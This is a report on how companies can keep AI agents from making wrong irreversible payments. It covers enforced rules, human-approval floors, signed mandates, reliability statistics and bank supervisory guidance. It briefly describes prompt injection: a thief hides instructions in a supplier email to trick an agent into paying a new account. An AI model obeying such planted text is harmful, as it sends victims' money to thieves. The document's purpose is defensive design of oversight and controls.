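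Clear instructions may still help a great deal. One piece of evidence is AgentSettlementBench, a small test that Nagu121 describes in *I tested whether AI can safely make irreversible financial decisions*. In 20 invented cases, an agent had to settle a cryptocurrency payment, reject it or leave it pending. The difficulties included delayed confirmations, wrong recipient addresses and conflicting data sources. Accuracy was about 100% under a strict policy, with no critical failures, but about 55% with open reasoning, with critical failures in about 28% of results.

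Nobody has reviewed the test, and the post doesn't name the model behind the strict result. Even if that model got all 20 cases right, its true error rate could be as high as 14%. The post describes the two modes as different ways of instructing the model, so the result is better evidence for writing down the criteria than for Nagu121's conclusion that a model should only recommend and fixed code should decide.

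Pacella and colleagues tested enforcement using 166 synthetic profiles of new employees, supplied by a company that runs contact centres. For each profile, a model chose standard checks, enhanced checks or mandatory human approval. The company's policy required human approval for 43 profiles, all of which combined high data access with a managerial or contractor role.

Without the floor, the small model Qwen2.5 sent none of the 43 for approval, choosing enhanced checks for every one. It still classified 74% of all profiles correctly as needing approval or not, because most didn't need it. With the floor, all 43 went to a person. The share of profiles that got the same decision in all three runs rose from 73% to 100%.

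The perfect result with the floor follows from the design, as Pacella and colleagues acknowledge, because the same policy supplied both the rule and the correct answers. The failure without the floor is more informative, but it shows only that Qwen2.5 didn't guess the company's rule, because the prompt didn't contain the policy. Decisions were also more stable with the floor because code often overrode the model, on 143 of the 166 profiles in one run.

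### Taking clear cases away from the model

De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, who work at the bank Santander, report a larger test in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026). They gave Llama 3.1 70B synthetic banking cases with five possible decisions, including approve, decline, defer and escalate. In one version, the model applied the bank's written policy on its own. In the other, code decided some cases by fixed rules, such as escalating any transaction above $1 million with a risk score over 0.7 and deferring any case whose file was less than 15% complete.

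On 300 ordinary cases, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 90.9%. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and about 0 for guessing, rose from 0.43 to 0.88.

The rules can't account for all of the 48.7-percentage-point rise in accuracy. They decided 32.7% of the cases, so they could have added at most 32.7 points, even if the model had previously got all of those cases wrong. At least 16 points must have come from cases the model still decided, where the researchers had also changed how the system drew up candidate decisions and checked explanations. The rules and the correct answers also both used the risk score, which favours the rules, and a real bank has no such answer key.

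The study also measured whether deferrals gave reviewers useful information. With the text policy, 27.3% of deferrals were empty, saying only that the case was complex and needed more review. With enforcement, the share fell to 7.4%, mostly because code wrote many of the deferrals from a template that named the missing data. The model's own deferrals were no better, and about 41% of them were still empty. A payments program should therefore write the clerk's task from the profile and not rely on the model's summary.

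Enforcement helped much less when the researchers removed information from the files. Accuracy was then 33.1% with the text policy and 38.8% with the rules. Warning flags in these files could only be present or absent, so a customer whose sanctions flag had been deleted looked the same as a clean customer. A low completeness score could still trigger a deferral. The supplier table avoids this problem by giving "unknown" its own rows.

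Neither version tested identical reruns, but Mandl and colleagues cite an experiment by Dhage that did, using agents on regulated tasks. Fixed sequences of steps, forced tool choices and output checks had mixed effects on reproducibility. Most configurations became fully reproducible only when software also checked the agent's plan against a schema before the agent called any tool.

### Confirming the steps that change something

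Checking every step of a run would be slow, and most steps only look things up. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined which steps separate successful runs from failed ones. It compared runs of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, each with a successful run of the same task. Steps that change something, such as issuing a refund, made up 14% to 18% of all steps.

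Each extra or missing state-changing step cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on retail tasks and by 87% to 96% on airline tasks. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, an 87% cut in the odds would lower that chance to about 34%. Each extra or missing lookup cut the odds by 1% to 19%.

Part of this difference arises because τ-bench scores the final database, so an agent that issues an extra refund fails almost by definition. But payments are similar, since unlike an extra lookup, an extra transfer loses money.

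Cuadron and colleagues then built a safeguard. Before each state-changing step, a second model describes the step in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The system also restates the rules for the main model and removes old material from its context. With this safeguard, GPT-5's success rate rose by 17.3 percentage points on the airline tasks and by 3.1 on the retail tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose by about five points on each.

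On a corrected version of the airline tasks, reminding the model of the rules added roughly ten points, about as much as asking the user did. The user was another language model with a script of what to ask for. *SABER* acknowledges that simulated users simplify human feedback, and a busy clerk may well confirm less carefully than a simulated user.

After the user replies, the safeguard lets the main model's next action run without another check, which would be unsafe for payments. The model could send the user a question about one account and then pay another. If the clerk instead approves a prepared payment, the program releases the same payment the clerk saw.

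### Signed spending mandates

Payment companies are developing a related control for shopping agents. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorized. Changes to a mandate after it is signed can be detected.

In the current version, a Checkout Mandate covers the purchase and a Payment Mandate covers the payment. Each can be open or closed. An open Checkout Mandate records the user's goals and limits before a specific basket of goods exists, and a closed one authorizes a finished basket. Either the user or the agent can give that authorization.

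IBM's *AI gets a wallet* explains the process using an earlier version's names for the two stages, the intent mandate and the cart mandate. A shopper might ask an agent to buy concert tickets the moment they go on sale. The shopper signs an intent mandate with a price limit and other conditions. When the agent finds tickets that meet those conditions, it generates the cart mandate on the shopper's behalf.

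Software can enforce only the terms of a mandate that it can check. *AP2 INTEGRATION*, a set of third-party notes from open-experiments, gives an example mandate for buying tickets. It has separate fields that code can check for the permitted merchant, the expiry date, whether the tickets must be refundable, and whether the user must confirm the basket. But the $500 price limit appears only in a sentence describing the purchase, along with the wish to sit close to the stage. That sentence has to be interpreted, and if a language model does this, the interpretation may vary from run to run.

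The signature shows who set the limits, but not whether the agent's choice within them was sensible. In the supplier case, a mandate to pay this supplier up to $50,000 would permit the payment to the thief unless it also named the supplier's old account. If it did name that account, the company would have to sign a new mandate before any money could go to new bank details, and it would be useful to phone the supplier before signing.

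Invoices may have to wait in any case, because the earlier version of AP2 listed real-time bank transfers only as a plan. Google has since added payments with no human present and given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that the new version is still a pre-release. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that a working group chaired by Mastercard and Visa will develop AP2 further, together with a Mastercard system for recording what users approved.

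Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that when an agent starts a transaction, the other side still has no reliable way to confirm who is behind it.

### When a finding is wrong

The model can still report a wrong finding, and code can catch the error only when it has something to compare the finding with. Suppose the supplier delivered half of the goods. The model reads the delivery note, misses the quantity and reports that the company owes the full $48,000. If the code checks only that the note exists and has the right order number, the company overpays. The company could add a check on quantities, but some facts will always need to be judged by a reader of the document.

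The table can't prevent such errors, but it can make them more likely to fall on questions where mistakes cost less. If the company overpays a genuine supplier, it can ask that known business for a refund or deduct the excess from the next invoice. It has neither option if it pays a thief, so the strictest checks should cover who receives the money.

Records can be wrong too. Pacella and colleagues' guarantee does not cover corrupted input, mistakes in the policy, failures to extract facts from documents, or prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in text it will read. The supplier's email is an obvious place for such instructions. No wording in the email can create a verification record, but a thief might phone the accounts department and persuade a clerk to create one.

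### Cases the table doesn't foresee

A fixed table covers only the questions someone put in it. Mandl and colleagues give a small example in which a coding agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers. The requirements don't mention lowercase letters, so one run may produce a program that accepts them and another run one that rejects them, though both programs pass every test.

A supplier's email might mention in its last line that the supplier has gone into administration. The company may then need to pay somebody else, but no axis covers insolvency. A model that reads the email could notice the problem, but the table would still return PAY if the answers on its axes were in order.

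The company can let the model use its judgement here to stop a payment that the rules allow, without letting it make one that they forbid. It adds a field for any other concern, and the table changes PAY to ESCALATE whenever the model fills in that field. If the model raises a needless concern on 1% of 1,000 clear invoices, the ten extra checks cost $400 at $40 each. The model won't notice every insolvency in every run, so the company should add an axis for any problem it has seen a few times.

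### Approvers who approve everything

In several rows of the table, the last step is a person, who may approve a request without reading it. Pacella and colleagues cite research on automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated recommendation even when it is wrong, but their experiment had no human approvers. The other experiments described here didn't measure how often a person stops a bad payment either, so a company shouldn't assume that human approval makes a payment safe.

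A careless approver stops only some of the bad payments. If the agent proposes paying a thief in 15% of runs and a clerk stops half of those payments, the thief still gets the money in 7.5% of runs.

The company can make approval more useful by requiring the approver to record facts instead of just clicking a button. The clerk in the supplier case would have to enter the number he phoned, the person who answered and the last four digits of the account that person read out. Code can compare the number with the one on file and the digits with those in the prepared payment. A dishonest or hurried clerk could still invent the call, but skipping it would no longer be the easiest option.

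Sending fewer approval requests may also help. In the earlier example, only 20 of the 1,000 invoices were unclear. A company that asks its clerk to approve all 1,000 sends 980 requests where the right answer is yes, which encourages the clerk to approve requests without reading them. A floor doesn't solve this, because it only makes decisions more cautious. In Pacella and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 sent 51 profiles for human approval with the floor in place, and eight of them didn't need it.

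### Whether the company still needs the model

If code checks the account, compares the amount with the limit and applies the table, some companies will have little left for the model to do. Pacella and colleagues concede that a plain rule would have been enough for their approval decision, and Mandl and colleagues advise using a model only where ordinary rules aren't enough. A company whose suppliers submit invoices through an electronic form, with an order number and a registered account, can match them by code and avoid run-to-run variation.

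The model is more useful when the facts arrive as prose. It can recognize that the third paragraph of an email announces a new bank account, that "the Leeds job" refers to order 4471, or that a complaint from the warehouse concerns this delivery. Code is bad at this, and a clerk would take longer. The model can do this work without authority to release money, though a misreading may still delay a payment or make the amount wrong.

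How the company should divide the work between the code and the agent depends partly on cost. If the code finds a verified account, a matching order and an undisputed delivery for 900 of 1,000 invoices, the company needs to run the agent only on the other 100. It can then afford to test the agent more thoroughly on the kinds of invoice the agent will handle.

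## What reliability to require before money moves

Even if the agent handles only 100 of every 1,000 invoices, the company has to decide how reliably it must handle them. A target such as "99.9% reliable" is too vague, because it could mean the share of invoices the agent gets right or the share of repeated runs that agree about one invoice. An agent can reach 99.9% on one of these measures while doing badly on the other.

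### Four kinds of guarantee

A company can ask for four different things before it lets an agent pay:

| Guarantee | Example | What it rests on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| An average error rate | The agent pays a wrong account on fewer than 1 in 1,000 invoices | A test on cases that resemble the real ones | The real cases change, or the errors fall on the largest invoices |
| Stability on each case | At least 95% of runs on this invoice end in the same decision | Repeated runs of that invoice | The agent makes the same mistake every time |
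| An enforced rule | No money leaves unless a verification record names the account | Code that the agent can't bypass, and true records | Somebody enters a false record |
| A cap on total loss | Payments to new accounts stop at $10,000 a day | A counter that covers every run of every agent | The cap is too high, or nobody notices the losses for weeks |

The error rate and the stability score are estimates from tests, and they are of little use for predicting whether the next payment will be correct. An agent that pays a wrong account on only one invoice in 1,000 could still pay the thief in every run of the supplier case. The rule and the cap apply to every payment, including those the agent gets wrong.

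An enforced rule doesn't protect against errors in the records it relies on. If two of the company's 1,000 verification records are false, the code will allow payments to those two accounts every time. The company therefore needs to test its records as well as its agent, for instance by phoning a random sample of suppliers.

A cap doesn't prevent a wrong payment, but it still limits the damage when the agent and the records have both failed.

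### What a clean test shows

Suppose the agent handles n test invoices without paying a wrong account. If its true error rate is p and the invoices are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, the company can rule out any error rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

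The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and when p is small the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 error-free cases, the company can claim an error rate below 1%. It needs about 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1% and about 30,000 to claim one below 0.01%.

One wrong payment in 300 raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If engineers then fix the fault, they need to test the fix on new invoices. A clean rerun of the same 300 would be weak evidence of reliability, because they designed the fix around one of those invoices.

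Running the agent on 30,000 old invoices would cost between $300 and $1,500, at the one to five cents a run that Mehta's figures imply. Finding the right answer for each invoice would cost far more, at $1.2 million if a clerk has to check every one at $40. The company can avoid most of that cost by using invoices that suppliers accepted long ago without complaint. But such an archive will contain few attempts at fraud, so a clean result on it is poor evidence of how the agent handles fraudulent invoices.

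### Eight runs and fifty cases

The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one invoice. If all eight runs end in the same decision, the exact 95% interval for that decision's long-run frequency has a lower limit of 63%. This limit is the solution to p^8 = 0.025, because the interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Khatchadourian reports the same figure for his own tests but labels it a Wilson interval, which is approximate and would give 68%.

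By either method, eight matching runs are weak evidence of consistency. An agent that made its usual decision only 63% of the time would disagree with itself in about 47% of pairs of runs, or more if its other runs were split among several decisions. A company needs 59 matching runs on one invoice to show that an agent makes the same decision on it at least 95% of the time.

Rerunning the same cases also can't replace testing more cases. Suppose a company tests 50 invoices eight times each, and all 400 runs are correct. If it treats the runs as 400 independent cases, it will claim an error rate below 0.75%. But the agent might always fail when the bank details are in an attachment, as they are on 2% of invoices. There is a 36% chance that 50 randomly chosen invoices include none of these, in which case rerunning them won't reveal the fault. Testing 50 invoices only supports a claim that the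 error rate is below about 6%.

Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of cases:

m × k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of invoices, k is the number of runs on each, and ρ is the correlation between the results of runs on the same invoice. For 50 invoices and eight runs on each, the effective number is 400 if the correlation is 0, about 89 if it is 0.5, and 50 if it is 1. The company cannot estimate the correlation from a test without errors, so the safe assumption is 50.

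Counting runs instead of alerts as the cases can make the interval much narrower. In an earlier set of ten alerts with eight runs each, nine alerts were stable. Khatchadourian gives an interval of 82% to 98% for this result, based on the 80 runs. The exact interval based on the ten alerts is 55% to almost 100%.

### One wrong payment a month

At a large company, even a very low error rate produces wrong payments. With 10,000 payments a month and an error rate of 0.01%, the company should expect one wrong payment a month. The chance of at least one is

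1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 = 63%

The company has a 26% chance of making two or more wrong payments in a given month, and it should expect about 12 over a year. The error rate alone doesn't determine what they cost. Twelve wrong payments of $200 come to $2,400, while a single wrong payment of $2 million could close the company.

A cap on each payment limits the loss from a single error. If errors are independent and the agent can't release more than $5,000 at a time, the company will lose no more than $15,000 in about 98% of months, because four or more errors occur in only about 2%. But a thief who finds an email that tricks the agent will send it again, so the company also needs a cap on total payments.

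Software can't cap losses directly, because nobody knows at the time which payments are losses. It can cap payments in a risky class, such as first payments to new accounts. The most the company can lose in that class is then

daily cap × days until somebody notices

If the cap is $10,000 a day and the real suppliers start complaining after 30 days, the company could lose $300,000. Halving the time it takes to notice would reduce that loss as much as halving the cap. For example, the program could send a notice of every payment to the address the supplier used before the change. A supplier who had not changed banks might then complain the next morning.

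### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A company can also lower the agent's error rate by letting it decide only the cases it handles well, an approach called selective prediction. Software scores each case, gives the agent those that score above a threshold, and sends the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the agent decides, and selective risk is the share of those that it gets wrong.

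With tool-using agents, Mehta's rule of accepting only unanimous answers reduced Claude's errors, but about one accepted answer in eight was still wrong. The rule also guarantees nothing about the next 200 questions.

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that adds a guarantee. The company starts with n past invoices whose correct outcome it knows. Each has a score, such as the share of ten runs that ended in PAY, and the program pays only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold can only reduce the number of wrong payments, because it removes payments and adds none. The method picks the lowest threshold at which

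(wrong payments among the past invoices + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest error rate the company will accept. If no threshold satisfies this, the program pays nothing. The chance that the next invoice leads to a wrong payment is then at most α.

The extra 1 in the formula counts the next invoice as an error, to be safe. The guarantee assumes that the past invoices and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The next invoice is then no more likely to be bad than any of the others.

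With 999 past invoices and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine wrong payments. For a limit of 0.01%, the company needs at least 9,999 past invoices with no wrong payments among them. That is about a third of the 30,000 in the earlier calculation because the guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over the sets of past invoices the company might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through more errors than the limit allows.

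The method also works with losses in dollars. If B is the largest possible loss on one invoice, the condition becomes

(n × average loss on the past invoices + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 999 past invoices and a maximum payment of $48,000, the company can't guarantee an average loss below $48 per invoice, even if its past record is perfect. The maximum payment alone adds $48,000/1,000 = $48 to the bound. With a maximum of $5,000, the company could guarantee about $5 with the same record. Capping each payment therefore tightens the statistical guarantee as well as limiting the damage.

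Exchangeability is a doubtful assumption for payments. Updating the model breaks it, because the old scores came from a different agent. A thief who keeps rewording an email until the agent pays also breaks it.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all invoices. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 invoices were unclear. A 1% limit allows ten wrong payments per 1,000, and all ten could fall on those 20, a 50% error rate on the invoices that worry the company. The company can calibrate a separate threshold for invoices with new bank details, but a 1% limit then requires at least 99 past examples of them. If such invoices make up 2% of the total, the company would have to process about 5,000 invoices to collect that many.

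No score threshold would help with the supplier's $48,000 invoice, because the score is based only on what the agent has seen, and none of that shows who owns the account.

### The standards proposed so far

Khatchadourian proposes thresholds for compliance agents. For alerts that should go to a person, decision determinism (how often repeated runs agree) must reach 95%. At least 90% of cases must also produce the same sequence of tool calls, and at least 80% of the claims in the agent's explanation of a decision must match evidence it retrieved.

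The test set has 15 alerts that call for escalation, so an agent must be stable on all 15 to meet the 95% requirement, because 14 would give it only 93%. Even 15 out of 15 shows only that at least 82% of such alerts would be stable, at 95% confidence. Confirming 95% at the same confidence would take 59 alerts, all of them stable.

None of the three thresholds concerns accuracy, so a company that used only these thresholds could accept a model such as Qwen2.5, whose decisions were consistent but usually wrong.

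*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, working draft, September 2026) proposes a standard document for each agent a bank deploys. The document records a claim that the agent works reliably within four limits: how much it does without a person, the setting in which it works, the actions it may take, and the controls around it. Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks.

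The draft grades actions mainly by how hard they are to undo. Drafting an email is fully reversible, blocking a card is partially reversible, and moving funds is irreversible. On this scale, an agent that acts on its own but only reads records is less risky than one that prepares a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click.

A bank using this scheme sets floors, or minimum acceptable results, before it runs any tests, so that it can't choose whatever standard its agent happens to meet. An agent that fails a safety floor gets no Profile, however good its average. Hsu and colleagues also reject a composite score. An agent that handles 990 routine invoices correctly but pays all ten fraudulent ones would score 99% overall and still fail a floor on fraudulent invoices.

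The draft's two worked examples require the agent to recognise cases outside its remit at a rate above a "mandatory threshold", but they don't give the threshold. The draft also lists the number of repeated runs as an open research question. A company therefore can't use the draft to decide whether 0.1% is good enough.

In the worked examples, a Profile lasts one month, or until a material change to the model, the tools or the controls. This limit is sensible because a test of last month's model is weak evidence about this month's. But a company that makes 10,000 payments a month would need three months of error-free payments to support a claimed error rate of 0.01%, and its first Profile would expire after one. It could test the agent on an archive of old invoices instead, with the weakness already described. For most companies, then, testing alone can't show that a current agent's error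 rate is as low as 0.01%, so they need enforced rules for the errors they can't accept.

Hsu and colleagues also propose a way to test whether human approval works. The company occasionally inserts a wrong proposal, such as a payment to an unverified account, and blocks it before it takes effect. If the clerk catches all 60 planted errors, the company can claim that he misses fewer than 5% of such errors. If the approval log shows that the clerk accepts everything within seconds, the draft classifies the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

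Industrial safety engineers have numerical targets for reliability. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a protective function that a plant rarely needs, such as an emergency shut-off, may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. Each level is ten times stricter than the one before, so level 4 allows 0.001% to 0.01%.

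A company can't simply copy these percentages. For functions in frequent use, the standard's measure is dangerous failures per hour, and a payment check may run thousands of times a month. For software, the standard relies mainly on prescribed development and verification methods rather than a measured failure rate. It is more useful to copy the way the standard applies the level to the shut-off rather than to the machinery it protects. A company can set its strictest requirement for the code that blocks payments to unverified accounts and a looser one for the model that reads the emails.

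### What bank supervisors require

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on April 17 jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), replaces the 2011 US guidance that Khatchadourian cites in support of replayable decisions. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

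The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes deterministic software that applies rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would therefore cover a bank's conventional fraud classifier, but not an agent that reads invoices or the fixed table that then decides on payments. For systems the guidance does not cover, the Federal Reserve expects banks to choose suitable controls through their ordinary risk management.

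The OCC has since addressed agents directly. On November 4, its *Super Intelligence* (2026), titled after the federal government's new term for AI, announced a framework for bank examiners that creates no new requirements. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may weigh seven factors in judging a use of AI, including the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, and how independently the system acts. Validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs are nondeterministic, according to the same summary.

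The OCC's AI supervisory framework puts autonomous payment bots in the highest of its four risk levels, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). But it doesn't specify an error rate that banks have to meet. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework has no mandatory scoring formula and doesn't assign fixed controls to each level.

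The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* lists limits on how fast an agent can act, circuit breakers that suspend it, and restricted permissions. Under the framework, human involvement should increase with the consequences of an action and the difficulty of reversing it. A reviewer needs the expertise, information and authority to refuse, because clicking a button is not necessarily meaningful oversight.

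Regulators are asking banks similar questions in person. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, describes US regulators asking what limits banks put on agents, whether banks can audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down.

Singapore's central bank has gone further in describing how such controls should work. According to Hsu and colleagues, the reference model it published with industry partners in July 2026 has software check an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action executes.

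These documents support enforced rules, caps and real human review more clearly than they support any threshold for determinism. They are also about banks and other financial institutions. The company in the supplier case is not a financial institution, so it has to set its own standard.

### Who bears the loss

PYMNTS reports that a bank remains liable if its AI breaks the law, and Steptoe makes the same point about consumer-protection rules.

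A company that pays a thief through its own agent usually has a weak claim against its bank. Under Article 4A, the US law that covers business transfers, a payment order generally counts as the customer's own if the bank checked it with a commercially reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. An agent that uses the company's login will normally pass that check. The recipient's bank can also generally rely on the account number alone, so a transfer marked with the supplier's name can lawfully go to the thief's account unless that bank knows that the name and number belong to different people.

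European rules give the payer more help. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if they don't match. If a bank skips this check and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it generally has to refund the payer. A program that uses an agent should stop the payment when the bank issues a warning, because a company that pays despite the warning will find it much harder to recover the money.

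### Near-zero error or ordinary clerical error

Some people want almost no errors or inconsistency before an agent acts alone. Khatchadourian quotes Anthropic's head of financial services as saying that people in the industry "do not have the luxury of inconsistent outputs". He would have a person approve every decision by the most capable models. In an example by Hsu and colleagues, a bank goes further and forbids its payments agent to move funds at all.

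The case for a lower standard is that companies already accept some mistakes by their clerks. They limit what each employee can approve, ask for a second signature on large payments, and insure against some of the remaining losses. If an agent makes no more errors than a clerk and works under the same limits, a company that demanded near perfection would pay more for the same result.

An agent that makes more payments than a clerk can lose more money at the same error rate. If both get 0.1% of payments wrong, a clerk making 50 payments a day will make about one error every 20 working days, while an agent making 5,000 will make about five a day. The agent therefore needs a lower error rate, a smaller limit per payment, or a cap on the total it can pay out.

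Agents are also more likely than human clerks to make the same error at the same time. After a model update, for example, 50 copies of an agent might all start trusting the same forged email. Hsu and colleagues raise the related problem that, when a bank builds agents on a shared platform, one template with excessive permissions would affect every agent at once.

A second approval helps only if it is independent. Suppose a clerk and a manager each miss 10% of bad payments. If they check separately, 1% of bad payments get past both, but if the manager trusts the clerk without checking, 10% do. A second run of the same agent is likely to help no more than the trusting manager does in catching a mistake that every run repeats.

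Insurance may cover less than the company expects. An opinion piece in American Banker, *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that standard policies leave significant gaps for generative AI. Before deploying the agent, the company should check whether its policy covers a payment the agent released, and whether the insurer requires somebody to confirm new bank details by phone. Insurance also doesn't help a supplier who is waiting for the money.

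It is reasonable to require near-zero error on conditions that code can check, such as the account number, the amount and whether the company has already paid. For conditions that depend on the model's judgement, such as whether a delivery was complete, few companies could afford the test that would confirm so low an error rate. A clerk's error rate is acceptable for these if the company can afford the largest total loss its payment caps allow.

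### Requirements that rise with the amount

A company can work out the error rate it can tolerate from the average loss it will accept. Let b be the acceptable average loss per payment, L the amount, and r the share it expects to recover. The highest tolerable error rate is then

b / (L × (1 − r))

Suppose the company accepts an average loss of $5 per payment.

| Amount | Share it expects to recover | Highest tolerable error rate | Clean test cases needed |
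|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0% | 25% | 11 |
| $500 | 0% | 1% | about 300 |
| $5,000 | 0% | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| $48,000 | 90% | 0.1% | about 2,900 |
| $48,000 | 0% | 0.01% | about 29,000 |

In the last two rows, the same $48,000 payment needs ten times as much evidence if the company can't expect to get any of it back. Because the table uses averages, it understates the danger of a loss large enough to bankrupt the company.

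The company could turn these figures into rules such as the following, with limits that suit its own finances:

| Payment | What the company requires before release |
|---|---|
| Refund of up to $20 | One run of the agent, and a daily cap on all refunds |
| Up to $5,000 to a verified account | Code checks the account, the amount and any earlier payment; about 3,000 clean test cases; a daily cap |
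| $5,000 to $50,000 to a verified account | The same checks by code, and approval by a person who passes tests with planted errors |
| More than $50,000 | The same checks by code, and separate approval by two people |
| Any invoice payment to a new account | A phone call to the number already on file, which a clerk records before the code will release anything |

The rule for new accounts applies regardless of the amount or the agent's past performance. Otherwise a thief could send a series of small invoices, each below the limit. The $48,000 payment to the supplier needs both the phone call and a person's approval.

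The company might start the agent with a limit of $500 per payment and, as evidence accumulates, raise it to $5,000 after 3,000 payments without an error. Larger payments attract more determined thieves, so it would be prudent to have a person approve the first few hundred of them. When the provider changes the model, the limit should return to $500 until the agent has passed the tests again.
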